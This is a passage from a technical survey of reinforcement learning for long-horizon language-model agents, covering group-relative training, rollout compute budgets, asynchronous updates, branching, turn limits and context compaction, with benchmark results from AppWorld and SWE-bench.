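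LOOP is a version of PPO without a critic. It compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. With 6 rollouts per task and only 72 training tasks, the best run raised success from 39.2% to 71.3% on the standard test set (Test-Normal) and from 21.0% to 45.7% on a harder set with unfamiliar apps (Test-Challenge). Much of the change was that the agent became more careful and persistent. It looked up documentation more often and gave up after a failed function call about a third as often as before.

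When training with LOOP, Chen and colleagues left out the hardest of AppWorld's three difficulty levels, reporting that these tasks did not help and even hurt. But in a separate experiment, the same base model solved 87 of the 90 available training tasks when sampled at 20 temperatures, for up to eight hours per task at each temperature. The other three tasks belonged to a single scenario that may have been underspecified. The model could therefore solve at least 15 of the 18 excluded tasks, given enough attempts.

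Pu and colleagues argue that such tasks looked harmful because the groups were small. They name two failures of common practice, signal starvation and policy drift. In signal starvation, small groups on hard tasks usually give no training signal, and occasionally produce a single success with an outsized advantage. In policy drift, repeated updates on a small pool of tasks narrow what the policy tries. At the same time, groups with both successes and failures become rare because the model has mastered most of the pool.

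Their method, CANOPY, deals with starvation by sampling 32 rollouts per task and keeping the hardest tasks. At a 5% success rate this raises signal coverage from 34% to 81%. It also puts no limit on how much the agent writes in a single turn, so that long recoveries from errors can run to their end within the total budget. Four choices address drift:

- A light penalty anchors the policy to the fixed base model.
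- Each batch of rollouts serves for exactly one update, so the policy always learns from its own current behavior.
- The loss averages over all the tokens that the agent wrote in the batch. Averaging within each rollout first would give the tokens of long rollouts less weight.
- The reward is pass-or-fail, since partial credit can reward progress in a wrong direction. (The section on intermediate progress takes up a theorem about when partial credit helps.)

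Training Qwen3-14B on all 90 tasks for 90 steps, with up to 50 turns per rollout, raised success on Test-Normal from 22.8% to 79.5%, averaged over four evaluation runs. With twice the turn limit and nearly twice the token limit at test time, success was 83.2% on Test-Normal and 66.1% on Test-Challenge. The single run submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9% and 67.6%, which put it first in February 2026. Groups in which every rollout failed disappeared within about 10 training steps. After that, the hardest tasks kept producing groups with both successes and failures long after the easier tasks had stopped.

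The approach also worked on software repair. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs checked by people, and to 50.2% with a larger budget at test time. Pu and colleagues excluded every repository in the benchmark from training. They switched to groups of 16 because these rollouts take more compute, strengthened the anchor, and added a small penalty for rollouts that produced no usable patch.

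To price each ingredient, they retrained the AppWorld model with one setting changed at a time.

| Change to the method | Test-Normal success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for tests passed | 77.7% |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% |
| No anchor to the base model | 72.5% |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch of rollouts | 62.1% |

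The two largest drops are hard to attribute to anything other than the changes themselves, but each change altered more than one thing. The run with groups of 8 used a quarter as many rollouts in total, which may explain part of its 16-point loss. Pu and colleagues call a comparison at equal compute the most important check still missing. Making two updates per batch also doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each one. Without the anchor, the policy's outputs became much less varied after about step 70, an example of entropy collapse, which a later section covers.

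The middle rows are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from one training run. When Chen and colleagues repeated LOOP three times, its score averaged 66.4% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If CANOPY varies as much, a 6-point gain from keeping the hardest tasks could be partly luck.

It is unclear whether starvation explains the earlier result. The cleanest test would train with small and large groups, each with and without the hardest tasks, but CANOPY's experiments lack the run with small groups and no hard tasks. The explanation also doesn't fit LOOP well. LOOP rewarded the fraction of tests passed, so rollouts that all failed could still differ in score. It also didn't divide by the standard deviation, so lone successes got no extra amplification. When Chen and colleagues added that division, their best run's score fell by 9 points, which is consistent with the worry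 about lone successes. Misleading partial credit might explain the harm from hard tasks, although in CANOPY's comparison partial credit lowered the score by only 1.8 points.

Pu and colleagues also cite Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) as another case in which hard tasks were measured as harmful in small groups. That paper, *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents*, adds feedback from code that fails to run. But *Knapsack RL* (2025) argues against filtering out hard tasks, because much of the learning happens when failures turn into successes. In practice, a hard task with a measurable success rate is worth keeping if the budget allows groups large enough to show that rate. The next section covers how much compute such groups need.

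CANOPY's results don't settle the dispute about the capability boundary. The trained model scored higher with one attempt (86.9%) than the base model did with its best of four (58.9%), and Pu and colleagues conclude that training added capability that resampling the base model could not reach. Four attempts are too few to show this, because the curves in the previous section usually crossed after tens or hundreds of attempts.

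Server stability mattered about as much as any of the algorithmic choices. Training runs leveled off near 47% before Pu and colleagues stabilized the servers that ran the simulated apps, and comparable runs afterwards reached 73% to 74%. A pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a crashed server from a wrong answer, so CANOPY discards rollouts when the server reports an error on its side. If every rollout in a group unexpectedly fails, it is worth checking for server faults before blaming the model.

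### Changing only the length

Long tasks tend to be harder in other ways too, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that require the same decision rules and reasoning but differ in how many actions a solution takes. One of them was Sudoku, where the number of empty cells set the horizon, according to *horizon length*, labindex's short index entry on the study.

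Increasing task length alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to both exploration and credit assignment. The coverage formula explains the exploration part. If the agent is equally skilled at every step, each added step lowers p by the same factor, and signal coverage falls with it.

The remedy in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* was to shorten the horizon, either by dividing the task into subgoals or by giving the agent larger actions that bundle several steps. The summary published with the paper reports more stable training and better performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation.

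Bundling steps into a larger action helps only when choosing that action is easier than choosing its parts. Suppose the 50-step repair becomes 10 decisions of 5 steps each. If the agent gets each decision right 90% of the time, p rises from 0.5% to 35%, and 8 rollouts give 97% signal coverage. But if each bundle is only as reliable as its five steps taken one after another, it succeeds 59% of the time (0.9^5), and p stays at 0.5%. A single command that renames a function throughout a program probably helps, because it replaces dozens of separate edits with one choice.

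Bundling actions into one turn also has a drawback when the agent needs to see the result of one step before choosing the next. Over training, LOOP's agent became about six times less likely to submit several blocks of code in one turn, a practice that relied on each block working. Sudoku doesn't have this problem, because filling a cell has a known effect. In *Act More, Decide Less* (2026), the agent varies the number of actions per turn as a compromise.

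Kim and colleagues also found that models trained with shortened horizons did better on versions of the task longer than those they had trained on, an effect the researchers call horizon generalization. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an online summary of the study, gives an example in which training on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells carried over to puzzles with 45. It adds that the skill did not carry over to puzzles that need a solving technique absent from training.

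This seems to contradict the results for the model that was perfect at 4 steps and failed at 16, and for Men and colleagues' model, which knew the individual steps but couldn't chain them. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. A Sudoku with more empty cells requires more decisions of the same kind, and the whole state of the puzzle is visible in the grid. In the 16-step tasks, the agent also had to keep track of more and larger accumulated results, and the experiment did not separate the effect of this from that of the number of steps. In the scheduling repair, correcting the fortieth function that relied on the old behavior is much like correcting the fourth, so practice on shorter repairs should carry over to that part. Tracing the bug through several modules is less repetitive, so there is less reason to expect the practice to carry over to it.

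### Finding a success and learning from it

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* lists scarce successes and misplaced credit as separate root causes of trouble on long tasks. The two problems need different remedies.

The repair at 95% success per step shows how credit assignment can remain a problem after exploration has succeeded. In a large group, each success has an advantage of +3.46 and each failure −0.29. A rollout with a correct first step still fails 92% of the time, because any of the 49 other steps can go wrong, and each such failure makes that correct step less likely. The rare successes slightly outweigh these failures, so the average advantage for a correct first step is +0.015. A wrong first step always ends in failure here, so its advantage is always −0.29. Training therefore favors the correct first step on average, but the signal varies greatly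 between rollouts.

The mix of successes and failures within each group helps to tell the two problems apart. If nearly every group on a task fails completely, the policy isn't finding successes, and dividing the final reward more finely won't help because there is almost no reward to divide. More rollouts, a shorter horizon or an easier starting point might help. If many groups are mixed and the success rate still doesn't rise, the problem is how training uses the successes, and methods that score individual turns are worth trying. Zhang makes the same distinction in a survey of 69 papers, which counts 56 credit-assignment methods and places exploration aids among the 13 that are only adjacent.

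Results from one such method fit this division. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns credit by comparing related steps across the rollouts of a group. On easier benchmarks, where plain GRPO solved more than half the tasks, the method added at least 12 points to overall success. On AppWorld, it added 2.8 points to GRPO's 24.8% on one measure and 1 point to its 20.7% on the other.

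## Budgeting the cost of rollouts

At 90% success per step, the 50-step repair needs about 312 rollouts per group for an 80% chance of a usable learning signal. Whether a training run can complete that many depends on how long each rollout takes, how many can run at once, and how much of the hardware sits idle. These factors limit exploration because they determine how many attempts the policy gets.

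### What one rollout costs

Each rollout involves setting up a fresh environment, generating text with the model, running the agent's commands and testing the result. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) timed these stages over 3,699 training rollouts in which a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model worked on software repairs. The table leaves out two minor stages, which together took 2.7% of the time.

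| Stage | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Share of mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting up the environment | 22 s | 8 s | 275 s | 2.3% |
| Agent execution | 841 s | 708 s | 2,801 s | 91.3% |
| Testing the result | 36 s | 4 s | 929 s | 3.9% |
| Whole rollout | 920 s | 770 s | 3,189 s | 100% |

Agent execution covers both the model's generation and the commands it runs. Setup and testing take little time on average, but either can occasionally take many minutes.

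Long rollouts also use more memory. Servers keep the intermediate results for earlier tokens in GPU memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every turn. Without the cache, a 50-turn rollout that added 2,000 tokens per turn would process about 2.55 million tokens to produce a text of 100,000. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cache can grow to tens of gigabytes for one long rollout. The server then has room for fewer rollouts at once and may have to drop one rollout's cache and recompute it later, so doubling a rollout's length can more than double the GPU time it takes.

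The computers that host the environments also add delays. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) ran fixed sequences of commands, with no model involved, on four kinds of host, from simple containers to full virtual machines in the cloud. The slowest kind took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest, but the gap shrank to 1.9 times on a realistic task that included copying a code repository and running its tests. A sequence of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest host and 42.5 seconds on the slowest. Over a million rollouts, that difference adds up to 5,316 hours of machine time, and an extra tenth of a second per action would add 4,167 hours.

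These totals are small next to the time the rollouts take. A million rollouts of the length in *LEGO-RL* would take about 256,000 hours, and 5,316 hours is about 2% of that. Slow hosts matter most when rollouts are short or the model is quick. The researchers all work at Daytona, which sells hosted environments, and a hosted environment started fastest in their tests.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

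In synchronous training, the simplest form, no update starts until every rollout in the batch has finished. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which collecting rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each synchronous training step. In the paper's own tests, which used shorter responses, it took 49% to 58%.

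Much of that time goes to waiting for stragglers, the few rollouts that take far longer than the rest. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HEDDLE*, write the time for a batch as

T = max over rollouts i of (queue_i + tokens_i × t × α_i + tools_i)

where queue is the time spent waiting for a GPU, t is the time to generate one token on an otherwise idle machine, α is the slowdown from sharing the machine with other rollouts, and tools is the time spent running commands. Because the formula takes a maximum, speeding up the average rollout does nothing for the batch unless the slowest one speeds up too. In their measurements of agent rollouts, the slowest took more than four times as long as the median.

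Adding machines doesn't remove the wait for the slowest rollouts in a synchronous batch. In the *LEGO-RL* timings, one rollout in a hundred took 53 minutes or more. A batch of 512 rollouts has a 99.4% chance of including at least one that slow, so it would nearly always take at least 53 minutes even if every rollout had its own machine. When Du and colleagues ran a large synchronous job to screen tasks, the system stalled 31 times at the end of a batch, for a median of 39 minutes and once for more than two hours.

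Slow rollouts are also hard to predict. Two attempts at the same task may begin with nearly the same code, but if one fails a test, the agent can spend many more turns fixing the code. Heddle, the system that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built, therefore updates its estimate of each rollout's remaining length after every turn, and gives priority and faster hardware to those it predicts will be long. This raised the number of rollouts completed per hour by up to 2.5 times.

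A cruder remedy is to start more rollouts than the batch needs and discard those still unfinished once enough have completed. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *DORA* that this biases the training data toward short rollouts. The bias could be especially harmful to exploration, because a successful scheduling repair has to go through all 50 steps, while many failed attempts will give up early. The discarded rollouts could therefore include the only success.

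### Training while rollouts are still running

In asynchronous training, the policy update does not wait for every rollout. New rollouts start as soon as old ones finish, and the trainer takes completed ones from a queue. In a 7.5-hour comparison, Du and colleagues completed three updates synchronously and seven asynchronously, and they report that asynchronous steps were 2.5 times as fast. However, the two runs used GPUs of different speeds. After correcting for this, a synchronous step takes 1.9 hours instead of 2.5, and an asynchronous step takes 1.0, so the speedup is about 1.9 times. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model to write machine-learning programs, reports nearly the same ratio, with 97.0 minutes per synchronous step and 50.8 per asynchronous step over 40 matched steps.

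Even so, rollouts remained the bottleneck. In the asynchronous *LEGO-RL* runs, the rollout slots were almost always full, yet the trainer spent 40.8% of its time waiting for data when the agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source program for running coding agents, and 66.1% when they ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Asynchronous training causes staleness, also called policy lag. A long rollout may begin under one version of the policy and finish after several updates, so the trainer learns from the behavior of an older policy. PPO and GRPO correct for this by comparing each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated it, but clipping limits the correction, and it becomes less reliable as the two policies diverge.

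Systems therefore cap the lag. If v counts policy versions, the rule that Hu and colleagues use is

v(policy in training) − v(policy that wrote the rollout) ≤ K

DORA keeps several versions of the policy running at once. Each rollout finishes under the version that started it, and DORA retires the oldest version only after all its rollouts have reached the trainer. Other systems interrupt a long rollout at each update and let the new policy continue it, so a single trajectory comes from two or more policies. In a 100-step test of DORA, training with K = 1 and with K = 3 both stayed close to the synchronous run, but learning was somewhat slower with K = 3. *LEGO-RL* uses a limit of 1.

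Asynchronous collection can also change which tasks the policy learns from. Short rollouts arrive first and fill the early batches, so a task that fails immediately can appear in training more often than one that takes an hour. *Frontis-MA1* checked for this in two runs and found little imbalance: every task's number of training steps was within two of the median. This doesn't show whether the longer rollouts of each task arrived later and were more stale than the shorter ones.

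Xu and colleagues argue for keeping training synchronous and making the rollouts faster. Their system guesses upcoming text from earlier rollouts, which often contain the same code, and has the model check several guessed tokens at once. When the servers are busy, it instead sends each turn to a machine that already holds that rollout's cache. It completed rollouts 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast with no staleness. This speedup is smaller than the one from asynchronous training, but it doesn't change the learning algorithm.

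### A budget for the 50-step repair

The machine time for one update is

environment-hours = tasks × rollouts per task × minutes per rollout / 60

The main *LEGO-RL* runs used 64 tasks per update, with 8 rollouts of each. At 15.3 minutes per rollout, that is about 131 environment-hours. With 128 environments running in parallel and no idle time, the rollouts for one update take about an hour. Rollouts for the 126 updates in those runs would take more than five days, not counting the time for the updates themselves.

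If all 64 tasks are as hard as the scheduling repair, a 90% success rate per step yields an average of 2.6 successes in the 512 rollouts, or about 50 environment-hours per success. At 95% per step, the average is about 39 successes, or 3.3 environment-hours per success. The next table shows how many groups would contain both successes and failures if the same 512 rollouts were divided differently.

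| Tasks × rollouts per task | Mixed groups at 90% per step | Mixed groups at 95% per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 × 8 | 2.6 | 30.3 |
| 16 × 32 | 2.4 | 14.8 |
| 4 × 128 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

By this count, more tasks always beat more rollouts per task. On the hardest tasks, though, the difference between groups of 8 and 32 is slight, because successes are so rare that nearly every one is the only success in its group. Larger groups then have a benefit that the table leaves out, because a lone success among 32 rollouts gets an advantage of +5.57, compared with +2.65 among 8, and so moves the policy about twice as far. Spreading the budget across more tasks also requires enough suitable tasks, and the CANOPY run on AppWorld had only 90.

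The third option is to let each rollout run longer. Doubling the time per rollout halves the number that fit in the budget, so it is worthwhile if it more than doubles the success rate. It could easily do so on the repair. If retrying failed steps in the extra turns raises success per step from 90% to 95%, the whole repair succeeds 15 times as often. But an agent can also waste the extra turns. The share of test attempts in which the agent used up its budget repeating itself rose from 1.6% to 5.4% over the *LEGO-RL* run with OpenHands.

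A budget based on the first few updates will probably be too low. In the same run, the average rollout grew from 47 turns to 83 and from 43,500 tokens to 90,900. Crashes, timeouts and failed setups also made between 2.4% and 7.1% of rollouts unusable, depending on the agent program. Groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail provide no group-relative signal. With OpenHands, these groups used about half the rollout budget, making up 44.7% of groups in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the last, even though Du and colleagues had selected tasks of suitable difficulty.

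Large laboratories work at a much greater scale. Meituan, the Chinese company behind DORA, used 4,096 accelerators (chips specialized for AI) to train a model with about 500 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues report that DORA collected rollouts up to 6.2 times as fast as the company's synchronous system on agent tasks, and 3.6 times as fast on mathematics and reasoning with tools, where the longest rollouts differ less from the rest.

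### Branching instead of starting over

Independent rollouts repeat a lot of work. Eight attempts at the scheduling repair will reproduce the same bug eight times. Branching avoids some of this by saving the state of the environment partway through a rollout and trying several continuations from there. A branch from a random point takes about half as much work as a full rollout on average. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this estimate to match budgets, treating M full rollouts with N branches each as equivalent to about M(1 + N/2) full rollouts. The branched rollouts yield M(N + 1) complete trajectories, so four rollouts with two branches each give 12 trajectories for about as much work as 8 full rollouts.

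Those 12 branched rollouts are less useful than 12 independent ones, because branches share whatever went wrong before they split. If a task has a single hard decision that the agent gets right 10% of the time, two independent rollouts have a 19% chance of at least one success. One rollout with a branch from its midpoint takes a quarter less compute. Its chance is still 19% if the hard decision comes after the midpoint, but only 10% if it comes before, because both branches then inherit the same choice.

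So the choice of branch point matters. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) splits one main rollout at the steps where the model's probabilities are most evenly spread over possible actions. *SPARK* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes the model on 300 example trajectories to write a special marker in its reasoning when it is unsure what to do. During training, each marker splits the rollout in two. Each task starts with four separate rollouts and ends with at most eight.

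The table gives success rates in percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In the random version, rollouts split with a fixed probability at every step.

| Benchmark | GRPO | Random branching | SPARK | Tokens saved by SPARK against GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 76.6 | 90.6 | 96.9 | 6.9% |
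| ScienceWorld | 21.1 | 45.3 | 69.5 | 47.0% |
| WebShop | 56.8 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 11.2% |

On task types absent from training, SPARK's lead over GRPO grew from 20 points to 51 on ALFWorld (80.5% against 29.7%) but shrank from 48 points to 38 on ScienceWorld (49.2% against 10.9%). Branching at the marked steps clearly beat branching at random, but random branching also beat GRPO by at least 13 points in every setting, so the choice of branch points explains only part of the improvement.

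Wu, Yang and colleagues explain the result with a formula. If the policy picks a good action at a key step with probability q, then B branches include at least one good action with probability 1 − (1 − q)^B, and these gains multiply over successive key steps. SPARK has far too few branches for the gains to multiply this way. Going from four rollouts to eight allows only four splits in total, an average of one per starting rollout.

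The experiments also show that branching can reduce diversity. With the total fixed at eight, four starting rollouts gave 80.7% success, two gave 67.6% and six gave 72.1%. Starting with two makes the search depend on a couple of opening approaches, while starting with six leaves little budget for branches. Some methods try to keep the search from concentrating on a few approaches. *SIPO* (2026) describes a selection rule that makes a point less likely to get another branch the more branches it already has. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its trees to make whole trajectories differ, and reports better results than a method that branches wherever the model is uncertain.

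SPARK also depends on the model recognizing when it is unsure, which the paper warns may fail with very weak base models. A capable model can also be confidently wrong. If the scheduling repair depends on an idea that the model has once in a thousand attempts, the model may take the usual wrong approach without any sign of doubt. Even a perfectly placed branch only shortens each try. If the idea has to come at step 30 of 50, restarting just before it saves close to 60% of the steps, but the agent still needs about a thousand tries.

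## Setting limits on turns and context

Every training system limits how long a rollout can run, in turns or in tokens, because long rollouts take a lot of time and memory. The limit also determines which strategies can earn a reward. A rollout that reaches the limit usually scores 0, so a plan that needs 60 turns fails under a limit of 50, even if the plan is sound.

A small change in the turn limit can change the success rate sharply. In the 50-step repair, suppose each try at a step works 90% of the time, and a failed try uses up one turn but does no other harm. With exactly 50 turns, the agent must succeed on every try, so it finishes in only 0.5% of rollouts. With 55 turns it finishes in 52%, and with 60 turns in 97%. A success rate near zero may therefore be due more to the turn limit than to the policy.

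Training under a tight limit can also shift the policy toward shorter approaches that succeed less often. Suppose the agent sometimes patches only the visible symptom of a bug, which takes 30 turns and passes the tests 10% of the time. Otherwise it traces the bug to its source, which takes 60 turns and passes 40% of the time. Under a limit of 50 turns, only the quick patch can earn reward, so training makes it more common and the thorough approach rarer. Under a limit of 70, training would make the thorough approach more common instead.

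*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in models that reason at length about mathematics. A model earns reward only for answers it finishes within the training limit, so it learns to stop before that limit and tends to do so even when a user later allows more tokens. One Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters ended nearly all its reasoning within 16,000 tokens, which the researchers take as a sign of its original training limit.

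Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, observed this kind of retreat in an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Their search engine often misses the right page unless the query has the right wording, so the agent may have to rephrase a query many times. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model once with a limit of 128K tokens and once with 64K. With the larger limit, 99.88% of test runs ended in a valid answer, compared with 66.97% with the smaller one.

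In the 64K run, rollouts kept hitting the limit, and then responses became much shorter and tool use dropped sharply. Reward and entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, both fell to near zero. In the 128K run, tool use rose gradually and leveled off. On XBench, a set of difficult search questions, the model scored 51.1% before training, 59.8% after the 128K run, and 22.8% after the 64K run. The 64K model's low score may come partly from a tighter limit during testing, so its drop in tool use during training is better evidence that the policy itself had changed.

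### Starting with a long limit

Setting a generous limit from the start avoids truncation, but a weak policy may waste most of the extra turns. An agent that has lost track of its task can keep acting until it reaches the limit. Under GRPO, these turns use compute and add noise to the update.

*AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that, in tests on a search agent, a fixed limit of 5 turns gave stable training but held performance down. With a limit of 10 turns, still short by current standards, the agent explored more at first, but training collapsed as it fell into redundant and repeated actions. The paper therefore introduced a schedule that starts with few turns and adds more as training proceeds.

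The best fixed limit depends on the tasks. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with fixed limits of 15 and 50 turns and with three schedules that vary the limit. They used AppWorld, the benchmark of digital chores, and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right functions over several turns. The table gives average success in percent.

| Limit during training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
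| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5 | 56.6 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1 | 65.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Stepwise, 15 to 50 (TTI) | 37.3 | 60.1 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| Linear, 10 to 50 (as in AgentGym-RL) | 36.2 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

The longer fixed limit helped on AppWorld, where one task can involve several apps, but hurt on BFCL, where training of the 7B model also became unstable. In a finer comparison of fixed limits from 10 to 80 turns, the 7B model's results plateaued between 30 and 60 turns on AppWorld and between 20 and 50 on BFCL, although longer limits required more compute.

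*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed limits of 25 and 75 turns in training a 9-billion-parameter agent that researches questions about images and text. Early in training, the two runs scored about the same on validation questions, but the 75-turn run then got worse. Tai and colleagues take this as a reason to start with a short limit. However, the 25-turn run also declined with further training, and both runs used continuous guidance from a stronger model, which may have caused both declines.

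### Lengthening the limit as the policy improves

A schedule is meant to keep early training stable and light on compute without permanently excluding long strategies. Most schedules raise the limit based on how long training has run. *AgentGym-RL* raises it at fixed intervals of training steps, and TTI raises it in larger jumps at the end of each stage. Tai and colleagues allowed 25 turns for the first 5 steps, 50 for the next 10 and 75 for the last 10. They describe this as matching the limit to the policy's ability, but they set the switching points in advance.

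Elastic Horizon instead measures how many turns successful rollouts take. It keeps the lengths of the latest 100 successes and finds the 90th percentile, P90, which is the length that 90% of them do not exceed. If K is the current limit, the next one is

K_next = 0.9 × K + 0.1 × (P90 + 10)

within a fixed minimum and maximum. The 10 extra turns leave room for longer attempts, and the averaging prevents sudden jumps. If the limit is 15 and P90 is 14, for example, the next limit is 15.9. The limit can also shrink. It stops moving when P90 is 10 turns below it.

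This rule gave the best result in every column of the table. The reason is less clear. On AppWorld, 50 turns is already on the plateau for the 7B model, yet Elastic Horizon beat the fixed 50-turn limit by 8 points. Either reaching the final limit gradually helps, or part of the difference is variation between runs, which was several points when Chen and colleagues repeated LOOP on AppWorld. Schedules don't reliably help, since TTI did worse than both fixed limits with the 7B model on BFCL.

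The rule can keep an agent from exploring longer solutions because it adjusts the limit using only successful attempts, and none of these can be longer than the current limit. If quick patches succeed in about 20 turns, the limit settles near 30, and the agent can never complete the 60-turn repair. If the limit is so short that nothing succeeds, it doesn't change at all. Zhang, Meng and colleagues acknowledge this cold-start problem and note that a single limit for all tasks may be too short for the hard ones. A schedule that raises the limit with training time wastes more turns, but it will eventually allow the 60-turn repair.

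### Replacing the history with a summary

A higher turn limit doesn't help an agent that has run out of context. Context compaction lets it continue by replacing the earlier part of the rollout with a summary. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, made this part of training for software agents with windows of 64K or 80K tokens. It works as follows:

1. After each turn, the system checks how much of the window is left. Compaction starts when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain.
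2. An added instruction asks the model to summarize the goal, what it has done and observed, unresolved errors, the current state and likely next steps.
3. The system builds a new context from the original system prompt, the summary and the last two turns in full. The agent continues from there, and can compact up to three times per rollout.
4. The tests run at the end, and the final reward applies to every part of the rollout, including the summaries.

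The last step trains the model to summarize, since it makes summaries that lead to a repaired program more likely. Li and colleagues use PPO with one rollout per task, because with groups of rollouts, training would have to wait for the one with the most compactions. They also shrink the advantages in earlier segments according to how much text the model wrote afterwards. Otherwise, a summary from the middle of the rollout would get credit as if the tests had run right after it.

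A summary can affect whether the agent succeeds, because whatever it leaves out is gone from the context. Suppose the summary in the scheduling repair records that the agent has rewritten the shared time function, but not which callers it has already corrected. The agent must then check them all again, or it may correct some of them twice and make appointments an hour off in the other direction. Li and colleagues measured the effect of summaries by keeping one agent fixed and changing only the model that wrote them. Success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, even though there was only about one summary per rollout on average.

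The next table shows what training added for two GLM models, with 30 billion and 106 billion parameters. All results are success rates in percent, with compaction on during testing. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks, and the SWE-bench figures come from 200 randomly chosen bugs.

| Training | SWE-bench, 30B | Terminal-Bench, 30B | SWE-bench, 106B | Terminal-Bench, 106B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
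| None | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries not rewarded | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With compaction, summaries rewarded | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Ordinary training made the smaller model slightly worse at continuing from summaries. Rewarding the summaries improved the results in every column, although a gain of 1.5 or 1.9 points on 200 bugs is only three or four bugs. During training of the larger model, rewarded summaries grew longer and more detailed, while unrewarded ones shrank.

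CompactionRL also beat training with a single 160K window, scoring 66.4% to 64.0% on SWE-bench. But the lengths weren't equal, because three compactions of an 80K window allow up to 320K tokens in total. When both models were tested with a single 160K window, CompactionRL scored lower than the other model, at 61.8%. Its agent had learned to work with summaries and lost part of the benefit without them.

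A simpler approach removes old tool results and keeps everything the agent wrote. Nong and colleagues kept only the five latest results in full. Their agent then made an average of 54.9 tool calls per question, up from 29.5, and its reward rose steadily in training instead of staying flat. They also found 55 rollouts in which the removed results had contained evidence for the answer, and the agent's own notes had preserved that evidence in 44 of them. The other 11 all had more than 40 tool calls, so this method also became less reliable on the longest searches.

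### Folding subtasks and grading summaries

Compaction happens when the window is nearly full, which may be in the middle of a line of thought. Context folding, which Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, lets the agent choose when to condense its context. The agent opens a branch for a subtask, such as finding where the program defines a function, and ends the branch by returning a short message. The system then removes the branch's intermediate steps from the context but keeps the message. With a 32K window and up to 10 branches, a rollout can use about 327K tokens in total.

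Training on the final reward alone did not teach this well. After plain GRPO, the agent finished within its context limit on 61.2% of SWE-bench tasks, down from 78.1% before training. Sun and colleagues therefore added penalties for filling up the main thread, straying from a branch's subtask and making failed tool calls, which raised the figure to 96.2%. The resulting agent scored 62.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions. Agents trained with GRPO from the same base model scored 52.7% with ordinary summaries and 54.0% with a single 327K-token window. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were much closer, at 58.0% for the agent trained with penalties, 55.0% with summaries and 57.4% with the single window.

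Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, keep automatic compaction but grade each summary more directly. A shared final reward penalizes a good summary if the agent later makes an unrelated mistake. RECAP instead measures how much the summary changes what the agent does next:

D = Σ KL(π(· | summary, later steps) ‖ π(· | full history, later steps))

The sum runs over the tokens the agent writes after the summary, up to the next compaction. KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When D is low, the agent acts much as it would have with the full history, and the summary gets a higher reward. A second signal trains the later actions to match what the model would do with the full history. Both are used alongside the usual reward for success.

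With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and a 32K window, GRPO with compaction solved 58.2% of BrowseComp-Plus tasks and 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and RECAP raised these rates to 62.8% and 51.1%. GRPO with a 128K window and no compaction reached 63.8% and 55.5%, so the summaries still left out something useful on the software tasks. The summary reward did little without the second signal, lowering the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.5 points and raising the SWE-bench score by 1.1. Jiang and colleagues also found that the agent trained with a 128K window got considerably worse when shorter windows forced it to compact.

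Matching the full history may hinder exploration. If the agent has spent 30 turns on a wrong theory of the bug, a summary that dropped the theory might help it start afresh, but the D term would penalize the change. Only the reward for success counteracts this penalty, and it can't do so if every rollout in the group fails.

### Training on short segments for long use

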